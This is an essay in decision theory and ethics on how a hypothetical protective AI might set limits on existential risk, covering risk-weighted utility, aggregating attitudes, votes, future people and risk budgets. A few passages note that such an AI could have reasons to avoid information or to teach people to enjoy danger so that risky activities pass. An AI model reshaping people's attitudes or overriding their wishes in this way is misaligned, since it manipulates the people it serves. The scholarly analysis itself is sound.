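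The other change limits the principle to choices that could cause harm. Suppose Pettigrew is choosing a holiday for himself and a cautious friend. Budapest will certainly be very good, while Bucharest will be either good or wonderful. He may choose Bucharest, because even the worse outcome is a good holiday.

Averaging people's risk functions can give a much lower limit than averaging their thresholds. Suppose the most cautious of the five people looks only at the worst outcome and the others have power functions that match their thresholds. An equal average of their risk functions then gives a limit of 0.73%, compared with 7.2% for the average of their thresholds. The boldest person has much less influence on the first average because no risk function can rise above 1. If the weights are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, from most cautious to boldest, the limit falls to 0.12%. Pettigrew leaves the weights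 open, so whoever chose them for the AI would largely be choosing how much risk it permits.

Pettigrew uses the weighted average to extend the conclusion of his extinction model to everyone. He argues that most people are risk-averse and future people probably will be too, so even a bold donor should choose cautiously on their behalf. But his result depends on giving the unlikely long happy future much less weight than its probability. An average of people's actual attitudes might well give it more weight, since most people who gamble give small chances of a large win more weight than their probability.

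### Whether other people's attitudes should count

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that a decision-maker has much reason to consider other people's attitudes to risk, except when acting as a legal proxy or an elected representative. If a person's attitude to risk is only a way of pursuing their aims, as Buchak holds, someone who wants to serve that person's interests has little reason to adopt it. If the attitude is part of what is good for the person, following everyone's attitude can conflict with treating people impartially.

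Thoma tests the first possibility by asking what a patient loses when her doctor takes a gamble she would have refused and the gamble pays off. If her caution was only a method for making choices, she has lost nothing, since she got the outcome she wanted. Thoma compares such caution to a shopper's habit of taking the left-hand of two identical lettuces, which nobody else has a duty to respect. But if the patient cares about the chances themselves, as Stefánsson and Bradley's theory allows, the doctor has deprived her of something she valued, even though the gamble succeeded.

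Another argument appeals to respect, and Mogensen connects it to the usual objection to paternalism. Someone who acts for another person's sake but follows their own attitude to risk instead of the other person's fails to treat that person's will as authoritative. This is arguably harder to justify if they accept that the other person's attitude is just as reasonable. Mogensen also reports a different argument from Pettigrew. Ethics may settle how good each outcome is, and evidence may settle how likely it is, but neither settles which risk function to use. Since no function is privileged, the decision-maker owes the people affected a justification for using one rather than another.

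These arguments are strongest when the person would normally have made the choice herself. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others*, a thesis on the regulation of AI in therapy, Zhou (2026) argues that when patients' attitudes to risk are known, deferring to them is the only appropriate response. Even then, Thoma notes, a cautious person may be happy for somebody more daring to act for her. With existential risk, nobody could ever have chosen the level alone. But a protective AI would exercise power over everyone, which makes it more like a government than a private donor. If people had authorised it to act for them, it would probably fall under Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's exception for elected representatives.

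### Caution or harm without consent

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also ask why cautious attitudes should count for more than bold ones. They agree that many people will want the leader to turn back, but attribute this to a duty not to put people at significant risk of harm without their consent. The other hikers haven't agreed to risk a fall, and that is a reason to turn back that doesn't depend on risk functions.

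They compare the two explanations in two cases. In the first, a patient agrees to a risky operation that is beneficial in expectation, and the surgeon doesn't know her attitude to risk. Operating seems permissible, but Pettigrew's principle seems to forbid it because she may well be risk-averse. In the second, someone gives a friend a raffle ticket instead of the equivalent in cash. The gift also seems permissible, although the friend may dislike gambling. Pettigrew can allow it only because he makes an exception for harmless choices, while an account based on harm needs no exception.

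The raffle is the better of the two objections. A patient who agrees to an operation has shown something about which risks she will take, so Pettigrew could count her consent as evidence. Buchak says that consent could replace knowledge of the person's attitude in her principle. The raffle, however, suggests that people's judgments depend mostly on the possibility of harm. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh don't claim that there is a duty to avoid harming people without their consent, only that such a duty explains people's judgments more naturally.

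The two explanations give a protective AI different tasks. If caution is a matter of attitudes, the AI can measure them and calculate a limit. If it is a matter of consent, the AI needs people to agree, and two of the five refuse even a 0.5% risk. Universal consent is impossible among eight billion people. The AI would then have to rely on the word "significant" and decide how large a risk must be before it needs anyone's consent, which is close to its original question.

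Favouring caution can also be the wrong way to help people who are already badly off. Hecht (2021) argues in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* that it is sometimes permissible to take a risky option for someone else even though a safer one has a higher expected utility. This is easier to justify when every option is bad. In Thoma's summary, the gamble must offer a chance of lifting the person above the threshold for a minimally decent life. Jonker, whom Thoma also surveys, thinks nearly the opposite, that not knowing vulnerable people's attitudes to risk gives especially strong reasons for caution. Hecht's view seems more plausible for someone dying of an incurable disease, but it is less clear that her need would justify exposing everyone else to the same gamble.

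Ordinary behaviour also does not clearly support Buchak's default. Thoma cites a meta-analysis of studies in which people made risky choices for others. They were sometimes more cautious than when choosing for themselves and sometimes less. Their choices for other people had little connection with their predictions of what those people would choose.

### Risk neutrality as an impartial default

If neither caution nor boldness deserves extra weight, the AI could ignore everyone's attitude to risk and weigh each outcome by its probability. Health economists often do something similar when they measure how much people value different states of health and then maximise the expected total. This approach treats everyone alike and avoids some of the conflicts that arise when people who differ about risk choose together. If attitudes to risk are only ways of pursuing one's aims, it also leaves out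 nothing that people value for its own sake.

However, a risk-neutral AI would permit a risk of up to 50% to double the future's value, while none of the five people would accept more than 30%. It is strange to call a limit impartial between them if all five consider it far too high. This problem disappears if their caution comes from how they value the outcomes, because the AI could include those values in its calculation and would then set a lower limit. But if they differ only in their attitudes to risk, the AI would be overruling all five to avoid taking sides.

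Kowalczyk and Venkatesh mention two other even-handed methods. The AI could average all the reasonable attitudes, or it could rank one option above another only when every reasonable attitude agrees. Suppose Buchak's limit on caution has a mirror image, so that the boldest reasonable person cares five times as much about the better half of the outcomes as about the worse half, and that both limits are power functions. Averaging the two equally gives a maximum tolerable risk of 50% for the larger gain, the same as under risk neutrality, and 6.7% for the smaller gain, compared with 9.1% under risk neutrality.

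If the method instead requires all reasonable attitudes to agree, then for the larger gain it permits a risk below 23.5% and forbids one above 93%. Between those figures it gives no answer, but the AI still has to permit or forbid the activity. If the AI forbids an activity whenever reasonable attitudes disagree, its limit is 23.5%, the same as if it had assumed the most cautious reasonable attitude. This default would make the method favour caution, though it was designed not to.

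### Leaving the level to a vote

The AI could instead ask people to decide. Thoma mentions the liberal principle that a state should stay neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life, and considers whether this extends to their attitudes to risk. If it does, the AI's designers shouldn't build their own attitude to risk into the AI. Scharding's proposal, included in Thoma's survey, would allow a public risk if it is acceptable given the population's average attitude to risk. Somebody would still have to measure those attitudes. In a vote on a particular activity, each person can take account of the probabilities, the values and their own feelings about risk without having to separate them.

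The disadvantage of a vote is that the result also reflects voters' mistakes about the size of the risk. People who think a 5% risk is 0.1% will approve activities that exceed their own limits. A protective AI could reduce this problem by telling voters the probabilities, but it would then have a good deal of influence over the result.

A vote can also give extra weight to caution by requiring a larger majority. If an activity needs the support of four of the five people instead of three, the limit falls from 1% to 0.1%. Häggström's demand for a solid majority would have a similar effect. Requiring a larger majority achieves much of what Pettigrew wants without choosing weights for a risk function, although somebody has to choose the size of the majority. It protects cautious people only when saying no is the safer option. If the vote is about a vaccine or another technology that would lower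 the total risk, the same requirement lets a bold or mistaken minority block it and keep everyone in danger.

Future people can't vote, and an election doesn't authorise the winners to take risks on their behalf. Representatives could vote for them, using the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, as Buchak recommends. Suppose five such representatives join the five people. Under a power function and Buchak's rough limit on reasonable risk aversion, each representative would accept a risk of up to 23.5% to double the future's value. The five people alone would have rejected an activity with a 20% risk by four votes to one, but the larger group would approve it by six votes to four. Adding representatives to make the decision more cautious would therefore make it much less so, unless a reasonable person can be far more cautious about extinction than Buchak's figure suggests.

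## Why risk attitudes are hard to combine

A protective AI could not hold a vote on every decision, so it would usually have to combine people's attitudes into a single ranking of policies. Economists have known a way to do this since 1955 for people who maximise expected utility.

John Harsanyi published a theorem about a society whose members all maximise expected utility and agree on the probabilities. As Nebel (2020) explains in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, the society's ranking of policies must also satisfy expected utility theory, and it must place one policy above another whenever every member prefers it. Harsanyi argued that a society meeting these conditions has to rank policies by adding up its members' expected utilities, though some people's may count for more than others'.

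The members' utilities can curve differently. In the running example with the larger gain, suppose the AI serves two people. The bold one assigns utilities of 0, 100 and 200 to a catastrophe, the safe option and a success, and would accept a risk of up to 50%. The cautious one assigns 0, 100 and 125, and would accept up to 20%. The AI adds their utilities to get 0, 200 and 325, so it permits a risk of up to 38%. If both people would accept a risk, or both would reject it, the AI does the same.

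The method works because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values. The AI gets the same answer whether it calculates each person's expected utility and then adds them, or adds everyone's utilities within each outcome and then takes the expectation.

The theorem does not settle how much each person counts. If the AI rescaled both sets of utilities so that the best future was worth 100 to each person, the limit would fall to 35%. A utility inferred from someone's choices among gambles also may not measure how well their life goes. In the example, each unit above 100 counts four times as much when it goes to the bold person. An AI with a sure benefit to give to one of two equally well-off people would therefore favour the one who likes risk. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, considers attitudes to risk intuitively irrelevant to such a choice, which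 involves no risk.

It also seems natural that a society should become more cautious when all its members do. *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?* (Hayashi 2020) proves that, as long as everyone's ranking of the certain outcomes stays the same, a society can meet this requirement and respect unanimous preferences only by copying one member's risk preferences. A society that uses Harsanyi's sum respects unanimous preferences, so it must sometimes fail to become more cautious when all its members do. The sum is still a reasonable compromise, and people who use risk functions have nothing as good.

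### One hundred tickets

Mogensen imagines two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who are equally wealthy, get the same welfare from any sum of money and have the same risk function, r(p) = p². A planner must choose between two gambles on their behalf, each decided by drawing one of 100 numbered tickets.

| Ticket drawn | Gamble E | Gamble F |
|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok nothing | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok nothing |
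| 90–99 | Afryea $5 million, Beom-seok $1 million | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok $5 million |
| 100 | Afryea nothing, Beom-seok $1 million | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok nothing |

Suppose again that the three prizes are worth 0, 1 and 2 units of welfare. Afryea and Beom-seok each face one of the two Allais problems. Afryea prefers the certain $1 million under F to her gamble under E, by 1 to 0.9901. Beom-seok prefers F's 10% chance of $5 million to E's 11% chance of $1 million, by 0.02 to 0.0121.

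The gambles are identical on tickets 1 to 89. On tickets 90 to 99, one person gets $5 million and the other $1 million, for a total welfare of 3. On ticket 100, one gets $1 million and the other nothing, for a total welfare of 1. The choice between E and F affects only who gets which prize, yet both people have the same preference about it.

Three plausible principles therefore conflict. Ex ante Pareto says that an option is better if it gives everyone affected better prospects. Anonymity says that two outcomes are equally good if they contain the same number of people at each level of welfare. Weak dominance says that one option can't be better than another whose outcome is at least as good whatever happens. Ex ante Pareto implies that F is better than E, but anonymity and weak dominance together imply that it isn't.

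The conflict disappears if Afryea and Beom-seok weigh outcomes by their probabilities. Afryea then gains 0.09 by moving from F to E and Beom-seok loses 0.09, so there is no unanimous preference to respect.

Although the totals are equal, choosing F might not be harmless. Suppose F also lowered each person's welfare by 0.001 units. Both would still prefer it, even though its total would now be lower on every ticket. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, who discuss a similar case, ask how a policy-maker could justify making a third party worse off to secure the option that the two people prefer. The third party would lose welfare for a change that only swaps who receives what.

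### How general the conflict is

The philosopher Simon Blessenohl showed in 2020 that a similar dilemma arises when people have different attitudes to risk. As Cibinel's *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) summarises it, a planner must sometimes choose either an act that everyone likes less than some alternative or one that is sure to turn out worse than some alternative.

Pettigrew gives an example with a coin toss worth 12 on heads and −8 on tails. Ann is risk-neutral, and Bob is slightly risk-averse, with r(p) = p^1.4. Under the first option, Ann takes the gamble and Bob gets 0. Under the second, Bob takes the gamble and Ann gets 1. Ann values the gamble at 2, so she would rather have it than 1. Bob values it at −0.42, so he would rather have 0. Both prefer the first option, but the second has a total 1 higher whether the coin lands heads or tails.

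Pettigrew concludes that the conflict is no special objection to risk-weighted expected utility (REU), since anyone aiming to maximise total welfare would choose the second option under any plausible decision theory. He thinks the conflict arises because people may differ in their attitudes to risk. That explains the case of Ann and Bob, but not that of Afryea and Beom-seok, who have exactly the same attitude.

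Nebel shows that even identical risk attitudes can produce the conflict under any decision theory that violates the sure-thing principle. Someone who violates it prefers one prize to another given one set of other possible outcomes, but reverses that preference given a different set. Suppose a planner assigns a different set to each of two people with these preferences, and can swap their prizes. Both people will prefer the same arrangement, even though the two arrangements have equally good outcomes in every state.

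Blessenohl's result requires people with different risk attitudes, but it assumes less than Nebel's about how society should rank outcomes. Nebel's holds even when people are all alike, as long as swapping their positions makes an outcome neither better nor worse, so a protective AI couldn't avoid the conflict by persuading everyone to adopt the same risk function unless that function was a straight line.

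### Which to combine first

Under ex ante aggregation, the AI evaluates each person's prospects using that person's attitude to risk, then combines the results. Under ex post aggregation, it combines everyone's welfare within each possible outcome, then weighs the outcomes using a single attitude to risk. If the AI uses the ex ante method and adds up Afryea's and Beom-seok's scores, F scores 1.02 and E scores 1.0022. If it uses the ex post method, adding up their welfare on each ticket and applying r(p) = p² to the totals, both gambles score 1.02.

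The order makes no difference for a fixed group of people who share all gains and losses equally. If everyone will either have a life worth 200 or be killed in the same catastrophe, the total rises and falls with each person's welfare, so both methods give the same risk threshold. The thresholds differ when different people can have different outcomes.

Suppose each of eight billion people has a future life worth 100. One policy exposes each person to an independent 10% risk of death, and another carries a 10% chance that everyone dies. With r(p) = p², each person's prospects score 81 under either policy, so an AI using ex ante aggregation is indifferent between them. Under ex post aggregation, the first policy scores about 90 per person, because almost exactly 90% of people will survive, while the second still scores 81. Counting only the deaths of existing people, an AI using ex ante aggregation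 would therefore give no extra weight to avoiding extinction, however risk-averse those people were.

Ex ante aggregation can also give the AI a reason to avoid information. In the version where F reduces each person's payoff by 0.001, the AI chooses F before the draw because both people prefer it. If it looked at the ticket first, it would choose E whatever the number, since nobody would face any risk by then and E would have the higher total. Looking therefore amounts to choosing E, so the AI should refuse to look. Nebel describes a planner in a similar position who must not turn over a napkin that would reveal the state of the world, even if turning it over would give everyone a small benefit.

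A different problem with ex post aggregation is that it can reject a policy that improves everyone's prospects. In another of Nebel's examples, a planner gives the worse of two equally likely outcomes three times the weight of the better one, and the worse-off of two people three times the weight of the other.

| Policy | State 1 (50%) | State 2 (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Cat 20, Dan 20 | Cat 50, Dan 10 |
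| Second | Cat 20, Dan 15 | Cat 60, Dan 20 |

Cat's possible results improve from 20 or 50 under the first policy to 20 or 60 under the second, and Dan's improve from 10 or 20 to 15 or 20. Both should prefer the second policy, whatever their attitudes to risk. But the planner values the first policy's outcomes at 20 in both states and the second's at 16.25 or 30, and chooses the first to avoid the chance of 16.25. Nebel points out that society faces that risk but no individual does.

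People who care about equality face a version of this problem even if everyone maximises expected utility. *Assessing risky social situations* objects that ex ante egalitarianism can imply both that climate change is harmless when judged in advance and that it will ultimately be catastrophic. The usual ex post alternative can override people's preferences even when no possible outcome contains any inequality.

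### What respect for people requires

Mogensen argues that anyone who wants to respect other people's attitudes to risk has to use ex ante aggregation. Buchak argued that we should defer to those attitudes because people should not have to bear risks they would refuse for themselves. Afryea and Beom-seok would each choose F for themselves, so F is the choice a planner could justify to both of them.

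This makes respect for risk attitudes hard to combine with consequentialism. If E's outcomes are as good as F's on every ticket, a consequentialist has no reason to prefer F. Pettigrew aimed his argument about extinction at consequentialists, who want to maximise total welfare. He uses the ex post method, applying the group's averaged risk function to that total, so he has no reason to prefer F either.

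In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), Pettigrew replies that the planner must justify the choice of risk function to the people affected, but not the final decision. He compares this to choosing probabilities. Suppose a gamble on the stock market gives a total welfare of 5 if the index rises and 0 if it doesn't, and the alternative is a certain 2. Asa thinks a rise is 50% likely, Bea thinks it is 25% likely, and neither is irrational. The gamble is better by Asa's probabilities and worse by Bea's. Utilitarianism doesn't determine whose probabilities to use, so the planner can choose probabilities that are justifiable to both of them without adding anything to the utilitarian account of value. Pettigrew thinks the same is true of risk functions.

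He accepts that the planner may then go against everyone's wishes. In his example, a safe option gives Asa and Bea 2 each, while a gamble gives 5 to one of them and 0 to the other, depending on the index. Both are cautious and prefer the safe option, but the gamble always produces a total of 5, while the safe option produces 4. The planner can explain that Asa and Bea each considered their own welfare, whereas the planner considered the total.

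Mogensen gives two answers. First, if only the pursuit of good outcomes matters morally, and that pursuit doesn't favour any particular risk function, a consequentialist has no moral reason to prefer the function that people share. The requirement to use it must come from some independent ideal of respect. Second, someone who accepts such an ideal should also find it disrespectful to choose E for Afryea and Beom-seok. It is a poor defence to tell them that E maximises the risk-weighted total under their shared function, because E and F would tie under any risk function.

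The second answer is persuasive. Pettigrew could let unanimous preferences break ties, which would give the right result for E and F, but not if F were made slightly worse. His reply shows that a utilitarian can consistently use other people's attitudes to risk, but not that using them in this way treats those people with much respect.

Cibinel considers abandoning the assumption that an outcome's value depends only on people's welfare. Suppose two patients are moderately ill. One medicine will completely cure one of them and leave the other ill, with each equally likely to be cured. Another will certainly give both a partial recovery. Respecting the patients' preferences means choosing the first medicine if both like risk and the second if both are cautious. A planner who does this and also respects dominance must hold that curing one patient is better than half-curing two when the patients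 like risk, and worse when they are cautious, although the welfare levels are the same in both cases. The value of the outcome must then depend partly on the patients' attitudes to risk. Cibinel finds that theories of this kind must either neglect welfare in some important way or favour some people over others in riskless choices because of how they feel about risk.

### People who may never exist

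Mogensen argues that ex ante aggregation fails for people who do not exist yet and may never exist. Most of the people affected by a decision about existential risk are in this group, whereas Afryea and Beom-seok exist whatever the planner does.

Suppose Clara will be born only if the AI permits an activity and no catastrophe follows. If the activity goes ahead, she has a 90% chance of a life worth 80 and a 10% chance of never existing. Her risk-weighted expected utility (REU) depends on how her possible outcomes rank by welfare, but she has no level of welfare in a world where she never exists. The AI therefore can't rank that outcome against a life worth 80, so her REU is undefined, as is any sum that includes it.

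Her expected welfare is undefined for the same reason, but this causes less trouble for expected value. The AI can add up the welfare of whoever exists in each outcome and take the expectation of the total. For a fixed population, this ranks options the same way as adding up each person's expected welfare. With a curved risk function, the two methods can rank options differently. The risk-weighted expectation of total welfare is still well defined when populations vary, but this is the ex post method, and Mogensen has argued that it does not show the right respect for people.

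Buchak's climate example appealed to future people's caution. It gave them a set of possible gains and losses, as if the same individuals would exist with or without limits on emissions. But over a century or more, a policy of that size would change who meets whom and when they have children, so hardly anyone would be born under both options. This undermines the appeal, because nobody in either population would have a complete set of gains and losses to be cautious about.

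One possible repair is to calculate each person's prospects assuming they exist. For every population that might come about, the AI would add up the members' risk-weighted welfare given that this population exists, and then apply the risk function again to the totals. Mogensen rejects this because of an example from Timothy Luke Williamson, which has three equally likely states and the risk function r(p) = p².

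| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | Afryea 4, Csaba 0 | Afryea 10, Beom-seok 0, Csaba 0 | Afryea 0, Beom-seok 10 |
| H | Afryea 4, Csaba 0 | Afryea 10, Beom-seok 0, Csaba 0 | Afryea 0, Beom-seok 10, Csaba 1 |

G and H differ only in that H gives Csaba a life worth living in state 3, yet G scores 6.67 and H scores 4.56. Under H, the same three people exist in states 2 and 3, so the rule treats those states as a single event and lowers the score because Afryea and Beom-seok don't know which of them will get the 10. Under G, Csaba doesn't exist in state 3, so the rule treats the two states separately and the penalty disappears. The way the rule groups states could therefore lead an AI using it to prefer that a happy person never existed.

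### The cautious child and the bold child

Even if possible people had well-defined prospects, their attitudes to risk could depend on the decision. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone choosing when to have a child. A child born during the parent's turbulent twenties is equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life, and will grow up wanting stability. A different child, born in the parent's settled thirties, is certain to have a merely satisfied life, and will grow up despising stability.

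Suppose the very happy life is worth 100, the satisfied life 50 and the very unhappy life 0. The first child is cautious, with r(p) = p², and values the gamble at 25, so by that child's standards the parent should have waited and had the second child. The second child is bold, with r(p) = √p, and values the gamble at 71, so by that child's standards the parent should have gone ahead earlier and had the first.

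The parent can't use this advice, because it depends on which choice the parent will make. It also implies that it is wrong to have a child who is certain to be satisfied, simply because that child will enjoy risk.

A natural response is to judge each option only by the attitudes of the people who would exist under it. By this rule, the early birth scores 25 and the later one 50, so the parent should wait. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that the rule fails in another case. A parent whose life will be turbulent anywhere can settle in a quiet suburb, where the child will grow up cautious, or in a hectic city centre, where the child will grow up bold. In both places the child has an equal chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, but each outcome is slightly better in the suburb.

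If the suburb adds 2 to each outcome, the cautious child's prospects there score 27, while the bold child's prospects in the city score 71. Under the rule, the parent must choose the city, even though a child's possible lives would be slightly better in the suburb and just as likely. The parent must also apply different risk attitudes to different options, which violates REU.

A protective AI would face these problems on a much larger scale. A strict AI might raise a generation that was bored with safety, and a permissive one might raise a generation that longed for it. Each generation could rightly complain by its own standards. If the AI judged every policy by the attitudes it produced, it would also have a reason to change people. In the running example, an activity with a 40% risk of extinction and a gain from 100 to 200 scores 72 by cautious people's standards and 155 by bold people's.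 The AI could make this activity acceptable by teaching people to enjoy danger, without making it any safer.

Pettigrew admits that uncertainty about who will exist makes risk attitudes hard to combine, but suggests that the AI should at least reject a risk if every population that might exist would reject it on its own account. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that all the possible populations will be cautious. They add that if the populations are cautious to different degrees, the same puzzles will return.

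### Three ways out

An AI could defer only to people who are certain to exist. Mogensen finds this reasonable, because moral philosophers who ask what we can justify to each person already have trouble with future people. Suppose a policy leads to a future population whose lives are worth living but much worse than those of the different people who would otherwise have existed. Nobody in this population can complain, since they would never have lived without the policy, so if the policy is wrong, it must be wrong for impersonal reasons.

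As long as extinction is possible under every policy, no future person is certain to exist, so the AI would defer only to people who are already alive. They may have good reason to accept large risks, as Bostrom's calculations for existing people suggest. The AI would need a separate, impersonal rule to protect the future, and would have to decide how to weigh that rule against its deference to existing people. One objection is that we usually think duties to particular people come before impersonal reasons, which would give those alive now absolute priority. Mogensen replies that our usual view of that priority may be mistaken.

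Some philosophers instead hold that a person who never exists has a welfare of zero. This would give Clara complete prospects, but Mogensen finds it as incredible as giving logic a temperature. It also means, alarmingly, that an AI that tried to respect possible people's caution could prefer that nobody was born. Suppose one of a million equally likely possible people will be born, with a 99% chance of a life worth 100 and a 1% chance of a life worth −100. The expected value of the birth is 98. But if the AI calculates the REU for each possible person with r(p) = p² and adds up the million scores, the total is about −2, which is less than the zero it would assign to no birth. As in Pettigrew's model, caution almost eliminates the weight of an unlikely good outcome but not that of an unlikely bad one.

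The remaining option is to add up the welfare in each possible future and weigh the totals using a single attitude to risk that doesn't depend on what anyone affected wants. This method works however many people exist, gives the parent consistent advice about the two children, and removes the AI's incentive to make people bolder. The AI's designers could still choose a cautious attitude, but they couldn't defend it as deference to future people. A sufficiently cautious attitude could also rank extinction above survival again, as in Pettigrew's model. And the designers would have to accept that the AI might sometimes choose a policy that every living person considered worse for themselves.

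## One standing policy or many separate decisions

After choosing a single attitude to risk, a protective AI's designers would still have to decide what the AI should apply it to. The AI could judge each request separately, or judge its whole policy for answering requests, including every risk it will ever permit. These approaches can give opposite answers to the same request.

As with the monthly limits on AI development, small risks per century add up. If the AI tolerates a 1 in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe per century, the probability that humanity survives 1,000 centuries is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. A 90% chance of surviving that long requires a risk of at most about 1 in 9,500 per century.

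| Risk per century | Survives 10 centuries | Survives 100 centuries | Survives 1,000 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 9,500 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An existential risk of 1 in 1,000 per century leaves humanity a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 centuries, which is only about a third as long as *Homo sapiens* has already existed. The expected future at that risk is still about 1,000 centuries, so a large enough improvement in each century could make the risk worth taking.

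### A threshold for each decision or a budget for all of them

A fixed threshold for each decision doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose the AI permits anything with a risk of up to 1 in 100,000. If people make 100 requests a century at that limit, the combined risk is about 0.1%. If they make 10,000, it is almost 10%. People could also split a programme with a 2% risk into 2,500 small experiments and get all of them approved.

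A risk budget limits the total risk instead. The designers choose a probability of survival, say 90% over the whole period the AI is responsible for, and each risk uses up part of the budget. Because probabilities of survival multiply, the AI can track the total by adding logarithms. A risk of x uses −ln(1 − x), and a 90% target allows a total of −ln 0.9, or 0.105. A 1% risk uses 0.01005, so the budget covers ten such risks but not eleven. Background dangers that the AI can't prevent also count against the budget.

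A budget for total risk handles protective technology better than a threshold for each decision. Suppose humanity faces a standing risk of 1 in 1,000 per century, and a new technology would halve it but carries a 0.5% risk when first introduced. A threshold of 0.1% per decision rules the technology out. Yet over 1,000 centuries the technology would raise the chance of survival from 37% to 60%, so an AI that counted the total risk would permit it.

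If the 90% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe has to hold forever, any constant risk per century, however small, would eventually break the limit, so the permitted risk must shrink over time. The AI could use half of the remaining allowance each century, permitting a risk of 5.1% in the first, 2.6% in the second and 1.3% in the third. The earliest generations would then get most of the freedom to take risks, although later ones might make better use of it.

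A budget also treats identical requests differently. Suppose humanity has survived ten risks of 1% each, and somebody proposes an eleventh with the same danger and benefit. Surviving the first ten hasn't made extinction any worse, but the budget forbids the eleventh. The AI could start a new 90% budget each century, but then the chance of surviving ten centuries would be only 35%. A budget therefore works only if the AI sticks to it, even though there may later seem to be good reason to abandon it.

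### Whom an artificial agent stands in for

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, describes a similar problem of scope for machines such as self-driving cars. These machines aren't morally responsible for what they do, so Thoma treats them as proxies for humans, but it is often unclear which humans. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. A car could stand in for its owner, who would otherwise have made each decision at the wheel, or for the designers and regulators who control thousands of cars at once.

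Suppose an automated rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma thinks that many people would choose the certain rescue and that this choice is neither irrational nor immoral.

Suppose a regulator has to set one rule for 100 such choices, each independent of the others. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average and almost never fewer than 100. The cautious choice seemed sensible for one emergency, but as a rule for all 100 it looks like letting about 50 more people die.

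Thoma's other example is a car that can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another vehicle. Many drivers would stay in lane to avoid any chance of killing two. Over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane would kill about 300 people, while changing lanes would kill about 200 and have less than a 1% chance of killing more than 250.

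Everyone in these examples is consistent, because the driver faces one decision and the regulator faces 100,000. But the designer has to program the car from one perspective or the other. MIT's Moral Machine website collected people's answers to crash dilemmas that involved no uncertainty. If designers asked people about risky cases in the same way, Thoma expects the answers would show some risk aversion, and cars that followed them would almost certainly kill more people overall.

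Engineers usually maximise the expected value of some objective, which means taking the regulator's perspective, often without anyone noticing. This approach has drawbacks of its own. Reasonable people disagree about risk, and a liberal state might prefer to let them choose their own settings. An owner may also have to live with the memory of a death caused by a choice she would never have endorsed. But designers do settle thousands of cases at once, and it would be strange for them to ignore the total. Thoma leaves the choice open and suspects the right answer varies with context.

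### When one loss ends the series

A protective AI couldn't decide on behalf of one individual at a time, because everyone shares existential risk. That puts it in the regulator's position, which seems to favour risk neutrality. But the regulator's argument depends on losses averaging out over many decisions. If one rescue in 100 fails, the other 99 are unaffected, whereas extinction leaves no later decisions that could offset the loss.

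| Number of decisions | Chance that always gambling on rescues saves fewer people than never gambling | Chance that permitting a 1% extinction risk each time ends in extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 10 | 17% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 63% |

Considering the decisions together makes gambling look safer in the rescue case and much more dangerous in the extinction case. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each propose an experiment with a 0.1% risk of extinction. Someone who accepts risks of up to 1% would approve any one of them, but if they all go ahead, the probability of extinction is 63%. The experiments' benefits would also add up, and an expected-value maximiser might still approve them all. But approving them all would not make a better result nearly certain, and that near-certainty is what makes the regulator's case so persuasive.

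Many of the AI's decisions would still resemble the rescues. A large world can absorb local accidents, failed harvests and recessions. Being very cautious about each of them would almost certainly leave people worse off. The AI could weigh these losses by their probabilities and reserve its caution for existential risks.

However, averaging can fail even for ordinary losses, because a single AI might make the same mistake every time. If the rescue gamble really succeeds only 30% of the time, 100 gambles save 90 people on average, fewer than the cautious rule would, and repetition makes a bad result more likely.

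### Why a plan and its steps can score differently

The economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept 100 such bets together. Samuelson proved that if an expected-utility maximiser would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to, they must also refuse the series.

Thoma shows that REU is consistent with both of the colleague's answers. If every dollar matters equally to him and r(p) = p², one bet scores −25 and two score −12.50, but three score 9.38 and a hundred score more than 4,000. In a single bet, the worst outcome is losing $100, which gets a weight of 0.75. In a long series, wins offset most of the losses, and the worst outcome, losing every bet, is extremely unlikely.

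Suppose the bets come one a day for 100 days. The colleague could pick the best plan at the start, which is to take every bet, and carry it out even on days when he would rather refuse. Decision theorists call this resolute choice.

Or he could choose with foresight, which is called sophisticated choice. He predicts what he will do later and makes the best choice now, given that prediction. On the last day only one bet will remain, so he will refuse it. That means he will also be considering a single bet on the day before, and he will refuse that too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so he takes no bets and gives up an almost certain gain. At the start, he would pay more than $4,000 for someone to force him to bet.

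Thoma argues that people who bind themselves to plans and consider all the decisions of a lifetime together will treat small bets almost exactly as expected-utility maximisers do. REU would then fail to justify the everyday caution that motivated it. Its defenders could let people consider fewer decisions at a time or abandon their plans. But the same risk function would then be compatible with taking all, some or none of the bets, and would give very little guidance. An AI's designers would therefore have to specify how far ahead it plans and whether it keeps to its plans, as well as its risk function.

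Repeating a gamble doesn't make an AI less cautious when the gamble risks extinction. Suppose each gamble raises the value of the future by 10% but carries a risk x of permanently reducing it to zero. With r(p) = p², a plan of n gambles scores (1 − x)^(2n) × 1.1^n times the present value, which is the multiplier for one gamble raised to the nth power. An AI that would refuse one gamble would therefore also refuse a hundred, and its limit stays at 4.7% per gamble however long the series is.

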